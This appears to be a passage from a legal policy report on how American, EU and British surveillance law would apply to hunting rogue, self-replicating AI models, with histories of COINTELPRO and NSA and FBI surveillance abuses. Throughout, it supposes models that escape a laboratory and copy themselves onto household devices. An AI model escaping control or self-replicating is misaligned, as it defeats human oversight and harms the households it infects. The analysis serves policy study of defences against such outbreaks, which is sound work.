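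Police have a much easier way to collect addresses without content. A pen register was once a machine that recorded dialled numbers, but since 2001 the law has covered internet addressing too. A judge must grant a pen-register order, without weighing the evidence, if a prosecutor certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation. During an ongoing felony attack on an internet-connected computer, senior officials can start collecting at once and apply for the order within 48 hours. This makes it the quickest domestic power to use against a spreading worm. But the order has to identify the line or other facility it covers, and a judge probably couldn't name a provider's whole network.

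### One warrant for many computers

The FBI's remote clean-ups relied on Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, in force since December 2016. A magistrate judge can normally authorise searches only within one of the country's 94 federal districts. Under the newer rule, one judge can approve remote searches across the country if three conditions hold:

- the investigation concerns a violation of the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that punishes damage to computers;
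- somebody has damaged the target computers without authorisation;
- the computers are in at least five districts.

"Damage" includes any impairment to the integrity of a system, so a secretly installed model would probably count. Officers must make reasonable efforts to give the owners a copy of the warrant, though a judge can let them delay doing so.

The rule determines which judge can sign the warrant. Its drafters expressly left the courts to decide how precisely the warrant must describe the computers. Google objected in 2015 that the proposed rule change raised constitutional questions for Congress to decide. A warrant must describe the place officers will search, and critics doubt that a list of technical criteria can do so when nobody knows whose machines will fit it.

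An earlier FBI operation suggests that a warrant can describe its targets by criteria. In 2015 the bureau took over Playpen, a website for sharing child abuse images, and used a single warrant to identify more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. Several courts held that the judge had lacked the power to authorise searches outside the district, but the amended rule has since largely removed that objection. Most trial courts that considered the warrant's description of its targets accepted it, because the warrant covered only people who had logged in to the site.

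By the same reasoning, a warrant for every computer that answers a worm's secret command would be quite specific. But a warrant for every computer running an unlisted language model would cover hobbyists across the country, and a judge should refuse it.

It is also uncertain whether a warrant to search and seize allows the FBI to alter a victim's machine. The Justice Department has described deleting malware as a way of seizing it. Owners seldom have a reason to sue when their computers work better afterwards, so courts have had few chances to rule on this.

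### Foreign intelligence after June 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let the NSA collect foreigners' communications from American companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the section was automatically repealed on 12 June, along with the rest of the title that contained it. Collection continues because existing orders stay valid until they expire. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) puts their expiry in March 2027. Companies must still obey instructions they receive under these orders, and they are still protected from lawsuits.

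If Congress does nothing by then, the government will generally have to return to Title I, the older part of FISA. It will then have to convince a court, one target at a time, that it has good grounds to believe the target is a foreign power or a foreign power's agent. The government could do this for only a small fraction of its nearly 350,000 targets.

The heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress in November to restore Section 702 of FISA. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that by 18 November nobody had settled whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, describes efforts by Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner to pass a renewal before newly elected members arrive. One pending bill would extend Section 702 unchanged,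 while another would require a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans. The warrant requirement would matter to a household whose address turned up in an infected server's traffic.

American agencies conduct surveillance abroad mostly under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. No court approves their foreign targets, and the traffic they collect may include Americans' messages. The order can't simply replace Section 702, because FISA requires a court order for most interception on American soil. Presidents have sometimes claimed a constitutional power to go beyond FISA, and that dispute may return. Six days before the repeal, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap, if one proved necessary.

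### Whether an AI can be a target

Nearly all these powers rest on the assumption that somebody is behind the activity, which will often be true. If a foreign spy agency runs a stolen model, the agency is a foreign power under FISA and the model is its tool, like any other malware. The powers are harder to apply to a model that nobody directs. No American court appears to have considered such a target, so what follows is an interpretation of the legal texts.

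FISA defines a "person" as any individual, or any group, entity, association, corporation or foreign power. The best argument for including an AI is that it could be an "entity", which the act doesn't define. But every other item on the list is a human or an organisation of humans, and courts usually interpret a vague word by the words around it. They have also been reluctant to read older statutes as covering AI. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that an AI system can't be an inventor, because patent law requires an inventor to be an "individual", which means a human. FISA's wording is broader, so that ruling is only weak evidence of how a judge might decide.

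Title I would not apply even if an AI were a person. Its definition of a foreign power covers governments, political factions and organisations, terrorist groups, and groups that spread weapons of mass destruction, and an agent of a foreign power generally has to act for one of these. In 2004 Congress extended the law to cover the "lone wolf", a foreigner who engages in international terrorism with no proven tie to any group. That provision lapsed in March 2020, and the government said it had never used it. A similar amendment could cover self-directed models, but Congress would have to define them in a way that excludes the agent programs people run on purpose.

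Section 702 also can't be used against copies in American homes, because the target must be a person outside the United States. For a copy abroad, the NSA might try to target the foreigner who owns the infected server or the stolen account. It would then be collecting a victim's communications, and officials would have to believe that the victim's account was likely to yield foreign intelligence. They might be able to justify that belief, since FISA defines foreign intelligence to include information about a foreign territory that relates to national security.

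Executive Order 12333 limits foreign intelligence to information about foreign governments, organisations and persons, and international terrorists. President Biden's 2022 order on signals intelligence permitted bulk collection against cyber threats that a foreign government, organisation or person had created or exploited. That might cover a self-spreading model from a Chinese company, but it would not cover one that escaped from OpenAI unless a foreigner exploited it.

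Criminal law has a less obvious gap. The computer-damage offences behind Rule 41(b)(6)(B) apply to "whoever" knowingly sends harmful code or intentionally enters a computer without authorisation. Early in an outbreak, investigators couldn't rule out a human culprit and could truthfully tell a judge they were looking for one. If they later concluded that a laboratory had lost control of its model by accident, there might be no crime left to investigate. OpenAI's staff did not set out to attack Hugging Face, so a serious intrusion can apparently happen without any person having the intent that the statute requires.

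Read literally, the Wiretap Act gives a rogue AI's traffic more protection than a human intruder's. The act bans intercepting data transfers, whoever or whatever sent them. One exception lets investigators intercept a computer trespasser's traffic, but the trespasser must be a "person", and the act's definition of that word doesn't include an "entity". A judge might well reject this reading, but investigators who relied on that could be sued if they were wrong.

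| Power | What the text requires | Change needed for a model nobody directs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search warrant | Evidence of a crime | None while a human crime is possible |
| Pen-register order | Relevance to a criminal investigation | None while a human crime is possible |
| Rule 41(b)(6)(B) | Investigation of a computer-damage offence | A new offence or a wider rule, once investigators rule out a human |
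| Computer-trespasser exception | A "person" without authorisation | Amendment by Congress |
| FISA Title I | A foreign power or its agent | Amendment by Congress |
| Section 702, if renewed | A foreign "person" abroad | Amendment by Congress |
| Executive Order 12333 | Foreign governments, organisations or persons, or terrorists | A new order from the president |

None of these changes would affect the household's rights. A model has no privacy rights under the Fourth Amendment, but the laptop's owner does, and officers who search the laptop for the model are searching the owner's property.

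### When a company does the searching

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and those who act for it. If Microsoft decided on its own to check Windows computers for known weights, the Constitution would not apply, though other laws and its own privacy promises would. A law requiring Microsoft to run the scan would almost certainly make it a government search.

When the government encourages a private search without requiring it, the degree of encouragement matters. The leading decision is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), about drug and alcohol tests on railway workers. Federal rules required some of the tests and merely permitted others. The Supreme Court treated even the permitted tests as government searches, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them and made clear that it wanted the results. If officials pressed Apple to scan for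 rogue AI "voluntarily" and asked for the matches, a court might treat those scans as government searches too.

The government's best argument for a mass search also comes from *Skinner*. The Court allowed the tests without warrants or individual suspicion because their purpose was to prevent accidents, not to gather evidence for prosecutions. A scan that only removed a dangerous model might be allowed for the same reason. However, the railway workers had taken jobs in a heavily regulated industry, and people at home have not agreed to anything comparable. In 2000 the Court struck down police roadblocks meant to find drugs, but suggested that one set up to stop an imminent terrorist attack would probably be lawful. A government relying on that exception would need evidence of a real outbreak.

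Most court cases about company scans involve child abuse images. Federal law requires companies to report such images when they find them but not to look for them, so courts have generally treated the scanning as a private search. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives the reports, is part of the government or acts for it. AOL's software had matched one of four pictures attached to an email, but NCMEC opened the email and all four pictures, and so searched more than AOL had. Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that software has matched but no employee has seen. A warrant requirement would matter little for a file of model weights, since opening it reveals little beyond the match, but it would matter a great deal if a classifier had flagged an agent's logs, which may contain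 the owner's letters and passwords.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies monitor their own networks for security purposes, and other people's with written consent, but it does not let anyone break into a stranger's computer. Companies can share technical signs of an attack, such as a control server's address or the fingerprint of a malicious program, with each other and the government, and the act protects them from certain lawsuits for doing so. Before sharing, they must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The act defines a threat by the action rather than by who carries it out, so it covers a rogue AI without amendment.

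However, a stopgap keeps the threat-sharing law's protection from lawsuits in force only until 11 December, and banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. If the act lapses, much of the sharing it covers would remain legal, but a company's lawyers would have to check each exchange against the Wiretap Act and the Stored Communications Act, which could take days while a worm was spreading.

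## What European and British law allows

European courts treat the storage of people's communications data as an interference with privacy, even if nobody looks at it. They therefore seldom need to ask whether the police have carried out a search, which is where American courts often begin. Keeping connection records, scanning devices and tapping cables would all count as interferences that a government would have to justify.

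Two courts set the limits. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which covers 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg applies EU law, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which no longer binds the United Kingdom.

### The test a search would have to pass

In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights restated that any interference with private life or correspondence must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be "necessary in a democratic society". The law must be public, contain safeguards against abuse and be clear enough for people to foresee when the authorities may use it. To be necessary, the interference must also be proportionate, meaning that its harm to privacy must not outweigh its benefit. The EU's Court of Justice applies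 a similar test but requires that limits on privacy go no further than strictly necessary.

A search for rogue AI would easily meet the requirement of a legitimate aim, since preventing crime and protecting national security both qualify. The legal basis would be harder to establish. A general power to fight cybercrime would probably be too vague, so a parliament would have to specify who may search which data, for what kind of model and for how long.

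Necessity depends on the alternatives. If investigators could find most copies by checking traffic against a list of known control servers, they would struggle to justify a classifier that examines everyone's traffic. Error rates matter most for proportionality. A detector whose alerts are right 9 percent of the time might be acceptable if an alert leads only to a private warning, but is unlikely to be acceptable if it leads to a home search. Neither court has set a maximum error rate.

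### Bulk interception and its safeguards

On 25 May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, ruled on the British interception system that Edward Snowden's leaks had exposed. It held that bulk interception is not unlawful in itself. Milford (2021), a barrister, explains that states have wide freedom to choose what kind of interception they need, but less freedom over the safeguards. The court wanted these to apply from start to finish, because the intrusion grows as an agency moves from copying traffic to searching it and then reading it. It listed eight matters that national law must settle:

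| What the law must settle | Example for a rogue AI |
|---|---|
| Grounds for bulk interception | An escaped model that threatens national security |
| When an agency may intercept a person's communications | Traffic on certain international cables |
| How authorisation works | Approval by a body independent of the government |
| How analysts select, examine and use the material | Permitted types of selector, such as control-server addresses |
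| Precautions when sharing the material | Limits on giving victims' addresses to other agencies |
| Time limits and deletion | Prompt deletion of clean households' data |
| Independent supervision | An inspector who can see the number of false alarms |
| Independent review afterwards | A tribunal that hears householders' complaints |

The old British system failed in three ways. A minister approved the warrants, with no independent check. Warrant applications didn't describe the categories of selectors analysts would use. Analysts didn't need prior internal approval to use a selector linked to a particular person, such as an email address. The court separately found the system gave too little protection to journalists' sources.

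A list of control servers would fit these rules fairly easily. Tracing an outbreak from one infected home to the next would be harder to fit within them, because most of the addresses would belong to identifiable households. In the earlier example of a seized TV box, an agency would have to search the contacts of 3,660 homes to reach the third list, and it might need to record a justification for each.

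Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque rejected the court's starting point and warned that the judgment opened the way to mass surveillance in Europe. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) points out that the court no longer treats access to the data as a separate interference. The underlying disagreement is over whether strict rules on searching can make up for copying the communications of people nobody suspects.

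### Weakening encryption

Podchasov's case began in July 2017, when Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism. Telegram refused, arguing that the six had used end-to-end encryption and that any means of decrypting their messages would weaken encryption for all its users. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this argument and held that the duty to decrypt was disproportionate. It also ruled against a Russian law that required messaging companies to store the content of everyone's messages for six months and the metadata for a year.

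A European government would therefore find it hard to justify weakening a messaging app for everyone because rogue agents might be using it. The ruling doesn't prevent police from hacking one infected laptop with a proper warrant. It also leaves some room for argument, because the Russian government offered no evidence that a narrower method of decryption was possible. Another government might defend client-side scanning by arguing that it leaves the encryption untouched, and the court has not ruled on that argument.

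### How long providers may keep everyone's records

The Court of Justice struck down the EU's Data Retention Directive in 2014. Since then it has repeatedly held that countries can't make providers keep everyone's traffic and location data just to fight crime. In its 2020 ruling in *La Quadrature du Net*, named after a French digital rights group, it set out what they may require:

| Data kept about everyone | Purpose | Main limits |
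|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | National security, during a serious threat | Limited period, which the government can extend if the threat continues; review by a court or independent body with binding powers |
| Internet addresses of the devices making connections | Serious crime or national security | No longer than strictly necessary |
| Customers' names and similar details | Any crime | Clear rules and safeguards |

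Flow records are traffic data, so the strictest rules apply to them. The court has not said how many weeks or months a national-security order may last, but an order made for other purposes is not lawful just because the period is short. In 2022 the court rejected a German law, meant for fighting serious crime, that would have required providers to keep traffic data for ten weeks.

In practice, a temporary power can last a long time. According to Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention plans*, data retention for national security has become effectively permanent in France and Denmark. A legal scholar cited by Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, notes that French prosecutors have affirmed a national security threat continuously since 1994. France's highest courts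 accepted this approach, but lawyers still dispute whether it complies with EU law.

The 2020 ruling also covers automated searches of everyone's traffic data, which is how a provider would look for a botnet without a list. A state may order such a search only during a serious national-security threat. The search must be limited in time, the authorities must publish general information about it, and a court or independent body must be able to review the decision. The models and criteria used must be specific, reliable, non-discriminatory and fixed in advance, and a person must check every match. A detector that kept retraining itself to follow a changing worm would probably not meet these requirements.

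The human check would also require a large staff. The detector in the earlier example produced about 109,900 alerts from 100 million homes. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 18,300 hours. Finishing within three days, before the copies doubled, would take about 760 people working eight-hour days.

### The 2024 ruling on internet addresses

On 30 April 2024 the Court of Justice relaxed its position on storing internet addresses, in a case about Hadopi, a French agency that sent warnings to people who shared pirated films and music. The court held that a country may require providers to keep everyone's internet addresses, even to fight minor offences. The law must ensure a "genuinely watertight separation" between these addresses and other types of data, so that nobody can combine them into a picture of a person's life. An authority can usually learn the customer's name without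 asking a court first, but it needs prior independent review if linking the data could reveal precise details of the person's private life.

La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) condemns the Hadopi ruling for allowing mass access for petty purposes. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) discusses what the ruling could mean for future retention laws. In a search for rogue AI, the ruling would make it easier to identify a home that has already triggered an alert, but it wouldn't let a provider keep the records of what each home connects to, which are needed to raise most alerts.

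The EU's police and judicial agencies, Europol and Eurojust, want providers to keep port numbers as well, which would help distinguish users who share an IP address. EDRi, an association of digital rights groups, warns that this could make the interference with privacy serious again.

### Whether a spreading model threatens national security

The Court of Justice requires a threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". It describes national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country's political, economic or social structures, or directly threaten its population or the state. This description does not require a human attacker, so a model that nobody directs could qualify as such a threat.

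Whether a rogue model counted as a threat to national security would depend more on what it did than on how many devices it infected. A model that spread to a million TV boxes and rented out their connections, as Kimwolf's operators did, would look like serious crime, and in an Irish murder case in 2022 the court refused to treat even particularly serious crime as a threat to national security. A model that was shutting down hospitals or trying to break into power stations would be a much clearer threat, even if it had infected only a few hundred homes.

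Before an outbreak, a government would have to show that the threat was "foreseeable". In the Irish case, the court said this requires sufficiently concrete circumstances, not just a general risk. Zhou and Freeman's forecast that small models may soon copy themselves is probably too general, especially as they acknowledge that no full rogue replicator exists yet. Logs showing that a frontier model's weights had left a laboratory would be far stronger evidence. A government would also want tests showing that the model could spread between ordinary, defended devices and cause serious damage, and some reason to think that connection records would help find it.

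This standard protects people from permanent monitoring based on speculation. But if retention starts only once there is evidence of an outbreak, records of the first infections may already be gone. Most EU countries reduce this problem with a "quick freeze", an order to preserve records that a provider already holds for its own purposes. Such an order could save several weeks of data, but only from providers that keep it that long.

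There is little evidence that general data retention works. Mildebrath and González Vidal describe a 2026 study of 11 EU countries, which found that crime fell a year or more after retention began, apparently because people felt watched rather than because police made more arrests. A rogue AI might not be deterred in the same way, so the study is weak support for using retention against one.

### What companies may do for security

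The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 prohibits anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or monitoring communications or the related traffic data without the users' consent, unless a law permits it under strict conditions. Providers must delete or anonymise traffic data once they no longer need it for purposes such as carrying messages or billing. Companies that scan private messages for child abuse images rely on a temporary exception to these rules, which doesn't cover scanning for AI models.

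The directive also requires anyone who wants to read information stored on a device to get the user's consent, unless reading it is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. An antivirus program that the owner installed could probably look for known weights. A scanner that a manufacturer added through an update and that reported to the police would need a new law.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data more widely, and an internet address usually counts as personal data. The regulation lets a company process such data for a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. Its introduction lists network security as a legitimate interest, including stopping malicious code and attacks, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Like the American exception for protecting a provider's network, this ground would more easily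 cover a search for a disruptive botnet than one for a quiet model. The GDPR also restricts decisions made by software alone that significantly affect a person, which might include an automatic quarantine.

Both laws may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on simplifying them. The Commission's original proposal would allow access to a device without consent to secure the device or a service the user has requested. If that exception survives the negotiations, a software maker's right to look for rogue AI without consent could depend on how the exception is worded.

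A pending case at the Court of Justice of the European Union concerns how much data providers may keep for security. A 2022 Belgian law requires providers to keep traffic and location data to combat fraud, malicious use of the network and security breaches. Those purposes are closer to a search for rogue AI than an ordinary police investigation is. On 3 September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court to find several of the law's rules unlawful. According to the Court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he objected to the breadth of the data and to letting providers decide what to keep and for how long.

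Szpunar also suggested that countries could order general retention of traffic data for more purposes, including fighting crime, if watertight separation stopped anyone from combining the categories of data. Berthélémy and Lund, who work for digital rights groups, object that this would abandon protections the court has built up since 2014. Szpunar's opinion isn't binding, and the court has yet to rule. Even if it agrees with him, the change might not help much in finding a rogue AI, because a search for infected homes has to combine addresses, times and volumes, which the separation would prevent.

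The Digital Services Act also forbids EU countries from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store. The rule covers internet providers and hosting services such as Hugging Face. In 2011 the Court of Justice applied an earlier version of the rule when it rejected an order for a Belgian provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music. An authority can still order a company to block a particular control server or remove a particular file. The rule doesn't obviously cover operating system makers, so a duty to scan every computer would more likely fail under the Charter or the rules on access to devices.

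### New retention laws under discussion

The European Commission had hoped to propose a new retention law by the middle of 2026. In July, *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not published its assessment of the options, and that doubts in at least one influential country had made a proposal less certain. Most governments want providers to keep data for around a year. EU data protection authorities warn that the 2024 ruling on internet addresses can't justify keeping more revealing traffic data.

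Germany's cabinet has adopted a narrower bill, under which internet providers would store customers' IP addresses and certain port numbers for three months. That would help the police identify a household without creating a record of every site it visits.

### British powers to intercept and hack

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced the system that the European Court of Human Rights ruled against. A minister still issues bulk warrants, but a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve them. Each warrant must be necessary for national security and normally lasts six months. Because warrants list operational purposes instead of individual targets, a model that no human controls causes fewer legal problems than in the United States.

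Bulk interception is mainly for overseas communications, but the agencies can use a separate warrant to obtain bulk metadata on domestic traffic from telecoms companies. Since a 2024 amendment, they can also search internet connection records for unknown people who used a particular service at a particular time. Such a search could identify every recorded visitor to a control server.

The act calls hacking "equipment interference". A bulk warrant allows it on a large scale, mainly to obtain information about people or equipment overseas. In an urgent case, the minister can issue this warrant before a commissioner reviews it, but the review must take place within three working days. Inside Britain, a targeted warrant can cover all equipment used for a particular activity, which might include computers that host a certain worm.

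These warrants authorise hacking to obtain information, so they don't clearly allow an agency to delete a model. For a remote clean-up like the FBI's, an intelligence agency might use an older power to interfere with property for national security. In 2021 the High Court ruled that a warrant under that power can't name a broad class of property and leave officers to decide what belongs to it. A warrant to clean up a worm would therefore need precise technical criteria, as in the United States.

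### Apple's encrypted backups

The British government can use a technical capability notice to require a company to maintain the ability to carry out warrants, including by removing encryption that the company applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it without permission. The police and intelligence agencies still need a warrant or other authorisation to access data.

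In February 2025 Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in Britain after reportedly receiving such a notice. This optional feature encrypts iCloud backups with keys that only the user's devices hold, so Apple can't read the backups even with a warrant. Apple challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals brought their own case.

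In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. Apple's first claim ended after circumstances changed, and the company brought another in July 2026.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) ruled on 19 November that the government could no longer keep secret the existence of the encryption notice it had served on Apple. The judges found that confirming the notice would give adversaries no information they couldn't find elsewhere, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). The government says that the notice only requires Apple to keep the ability to help investigators, and that strict safeguards apply.

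The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear the question in the first half of 2027. The challengers can point to the Strasbourg ruling against weakening encryption for everyone. The government may reply that Apple chose to withdraw an optional feature in Britain and did not weaken it elsewhere. The anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that users outside Britain could still turn the feature on as of 21 November.

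The British government might try to use a similar notice to make Apple or Microsoft build a scanner for rogue AI. But a notice can only support powers that exist elsewhere in British law, and none clearly allows a search of every computer in the country. If the government tried anyway, the public might not find out. The tribunal's decision relied heavily on how much about Apple's notice had already leaked, so it may not help the public learn about a notice that no newspaper has reported.

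## What happened to earlier powers of mass monitoring

Legal limits protect people only if agencies follow them, and earlier monitoring programmes show how often agencies did. These programmes gathered much of what a search for rogue AI would need, such as connection records and intercepted messages, though none of them searched for AI models.

### COINTELPRO

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a series of secret operations called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". Its stated purposes were to protect national security and prevent violence. A Senate committee led by Frank Church later investigated the program. The committee's staff report, *COINTELPRO* (1976), adds a third purpose, which was to maintain the existing social and political order.

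The programme began with the Communist Party and grew to cover the Socialist Workers Party, white hate groups, black nationalists and the "New Left". The FBI used these labels loosely. One of its supervisors told the committee that nobody had strictly defined the New Left, and the black nationalist category included Martin Luther King's organisation, which was committed to nonviolence.

The FBI gathered information through informants, wiretaps, hidden microphones and burglaries, and used it to break up marriages, get people fired and set groups against one another. It had started listening to Martin Luther King Jr. on the theory that communists were influencing him. In 1964 it sent him recordings from his hotel rooms with an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

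FBI officials credited COINTELPRO with weakening the Ku Klux Klan. They may be partly right, but ordinary prosecutions were weakening the Klan in the same years, so it is hard to say how much the covert operations added.

COINTELPRO came to light after burglars took files from a small FBI office in Pennsylvania in March 1971 and posted copies to newspapers. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, ended the programme the next month. According to HeinOnline (2026), the Watergate scandal then added to public mistrust and to calls for an investigation. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) concluded that the agencies had regularly collected personal and political information "irrelevant to any legitimate governmental interest".

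They also exposed a programme closer to modern bulk collection. For 30 years American telegraph companies had given the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams. The agencies wanted foreign governments' messages, but in the 1960s the NSA began searching the same telegrams for the names of American protesters, which required a new list of names but no new source of data.

The attorney general issued guidelines in 1976 that limited the FBI's domestic investigations, and Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978. Some of the limits have since loosened. Since 2008 the FBI has been able to open an "assessment", a preliminary inquiry, without particular facts to justify suspicion. Congress's audit office found that the FBI relies on its staff to report their own breaches of the rules on assessments (GAO, 2026). The FBI acknowledged that self-reporting probably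 misses some breaches, but it had not examined whether other tools could find them.

### The telephone records programme

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA began collecting records of nearly every call that certain American phone companies handled. It wanted to find unknown accomplices of foreign terrorists inside the United States. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call but not what anyone said, and the NSA kept them for five years. An analyst started from a suspicious number and followed its contacts for up to three steps, much as investigators might follow the contacts of a seized TV box.

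From 2006 the surveillance court approved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. The court accepted that everyone's records were relevant, because the NSA needed all of them to find the few that mattered. This interpretation of a public law stayed secret until Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders in June 2013.

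By then the NSA had already broken the court's rules. In early 2009 the government admitted that the agency had been comparing new records daily with a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 had passed the required check for suspicion. The NSA said that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. For several months the court made the agency seek permission for each search.

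The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, reviewed the results and reported in 2014 that it could not identify "a single instance" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, as quoted in beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report*. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. A three-to-two majority of the board also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme.

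Congress ended the bulk programme in 2015. Under the replacement, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order based on reasonable suspicion about a particular number or other search term. Each order still covered that target's contacts and their contacts. PCLOB found that 14 orders in 2018 produced 434 million records about more than 19 million phone numbers, or roughly 1.4 million numbers per order. The 434 million include duplicates and calls by marketing firms. Even so, requiring suspicion about the initial search term did little to limit how many unsuspected people had their records collected, because each order extended to contacts.

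The replacement cost over $100 million in three years, according to PCLOB, and produced 15 intelligence reports. The FBI learned something new from two of them. One led the FBI to check a person and take no further action, and the other led it to open an investigation (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*). PCLOB knew of no case in which the NSA had tried to get around the new limits, but errors in the data kept recurring. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019, and the authority for it lapsed in 2020.

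### FBI searches of Section 702 data

The targets of Section 702 had to be foreigners abroad, but the data also included their messages with Americans. The FBI receives the data on about 3 percent of targets and can search it for an American's name or email address if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes how FBI staff violated this rule. Justice Department lawyers who audited the searches found few serious problems until about 2016, when improper searches began to rise. Many were batch jobs, in which one person searches for a long list of names with a single justification. One batch listed more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and another listed people arrested during the protests of summer 2020. FBI staff also searched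 for members of Congress and for suspects in the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. When the government published a court opinion on these violations in May 2023, newspapers reported more than 278,000 improper searches.

Most of the causes were mundane. The FBI's systems included Section 702 data in searches by default, so some staff searched it without knowing. Others misunderstood the rule, and their superiors disagreed about what it meant. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) reports that the FBI interpreted the rule much more broadly than the Justice Department lawyers who checked its work.

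Those lawyers reported the violations to the surveillance court, which held in 2018 that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, were inconsistent with the law and the Fourth Amendment. The public learned of the ruling a year later. In 2021 the FBI changed the default setting and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches. In 2024 Congress required prior approval for nearly every search about an American and an audit of every such search.

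Compliance then improved greatly. Of 9,089 searches about Americans in the year after the 2024 law, auditors judged 127 improper, or 1.4 percent. Of the 68 that failed the main legal test, 37 were typing errors and 18 lacked enough facts to justify them. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on the auditors' judgements and covered only one year, so it declined to conclude that the problems were over. It also found that a filtering tool had generated searches the FBI did not track. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, points to a more recent court ruling that found significant compliance problems.

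The number of searches fell even more sharply. ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* lists 119,383 search terms about Americans in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024. The figure rose by about a third in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026), but was still 94 percent below the 2022 level.

### What Section 702 achieved, and what the new rules cost

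The oversight board that found little value in the phone records has repeatedly found Section 702 valuable. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) credits Section 702 with helping to stop an Islamic State-inspired attack on a concert in Europe. In another case, the FBI used data from the program to discover a Chinese attempt to hack an American transport hub and warned the operators. The board's staff wrote this report when the board had too few members to vote on it.

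Section 702 data appeared in 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025, and in 95 percent of one category of FBI reporting on cyber threats. These percentages show that analysts rely on the data, but they don't measure how much analysts would have missed without it. The individual cases are better evidence, although the agencies chose them and outsiders can't check the classified details.

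Section 702 collection targets a particular foreigner's account and obtains what the person wrote. The original phone programme collected only numbers and times, but did so for everyone's calls. The flow records of a whole country would be more like the phone records.

The restrictions on FBI searches may also discourage useful ones. PCLOB lists reasons why staff might avoid searches they ought to run, including the paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment for a small mistake. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has systematically studied why the number of searches fell, so nobody knows how many of the missing searches were needless, but some would have protected people. An agent who hesitates to search for a hacking victim's address might never warn that person, and most households with a rogue AI would be victims too.

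### Employees who spied on people they knew

Some people with access to surveillance systems also abused them for personal reasons. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) confirmed 12 cases of intentional misuse of the agency's surveillance powers since January 2003. One man searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access to the system. A woman listened to her husband's calls after finding a foreign number in his phone.

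The NSA found most cases of misuse through its own audits, employees' confessions and lie-detector interviews, according to a news report reproduced on the blog The Gipster (2013). It referred at least six cases to the Justice Department. The Associated Press's *NSA watchdog details surveillance misuse* (2013) reports that nearly all the employees were able to leave before the agency punished them.

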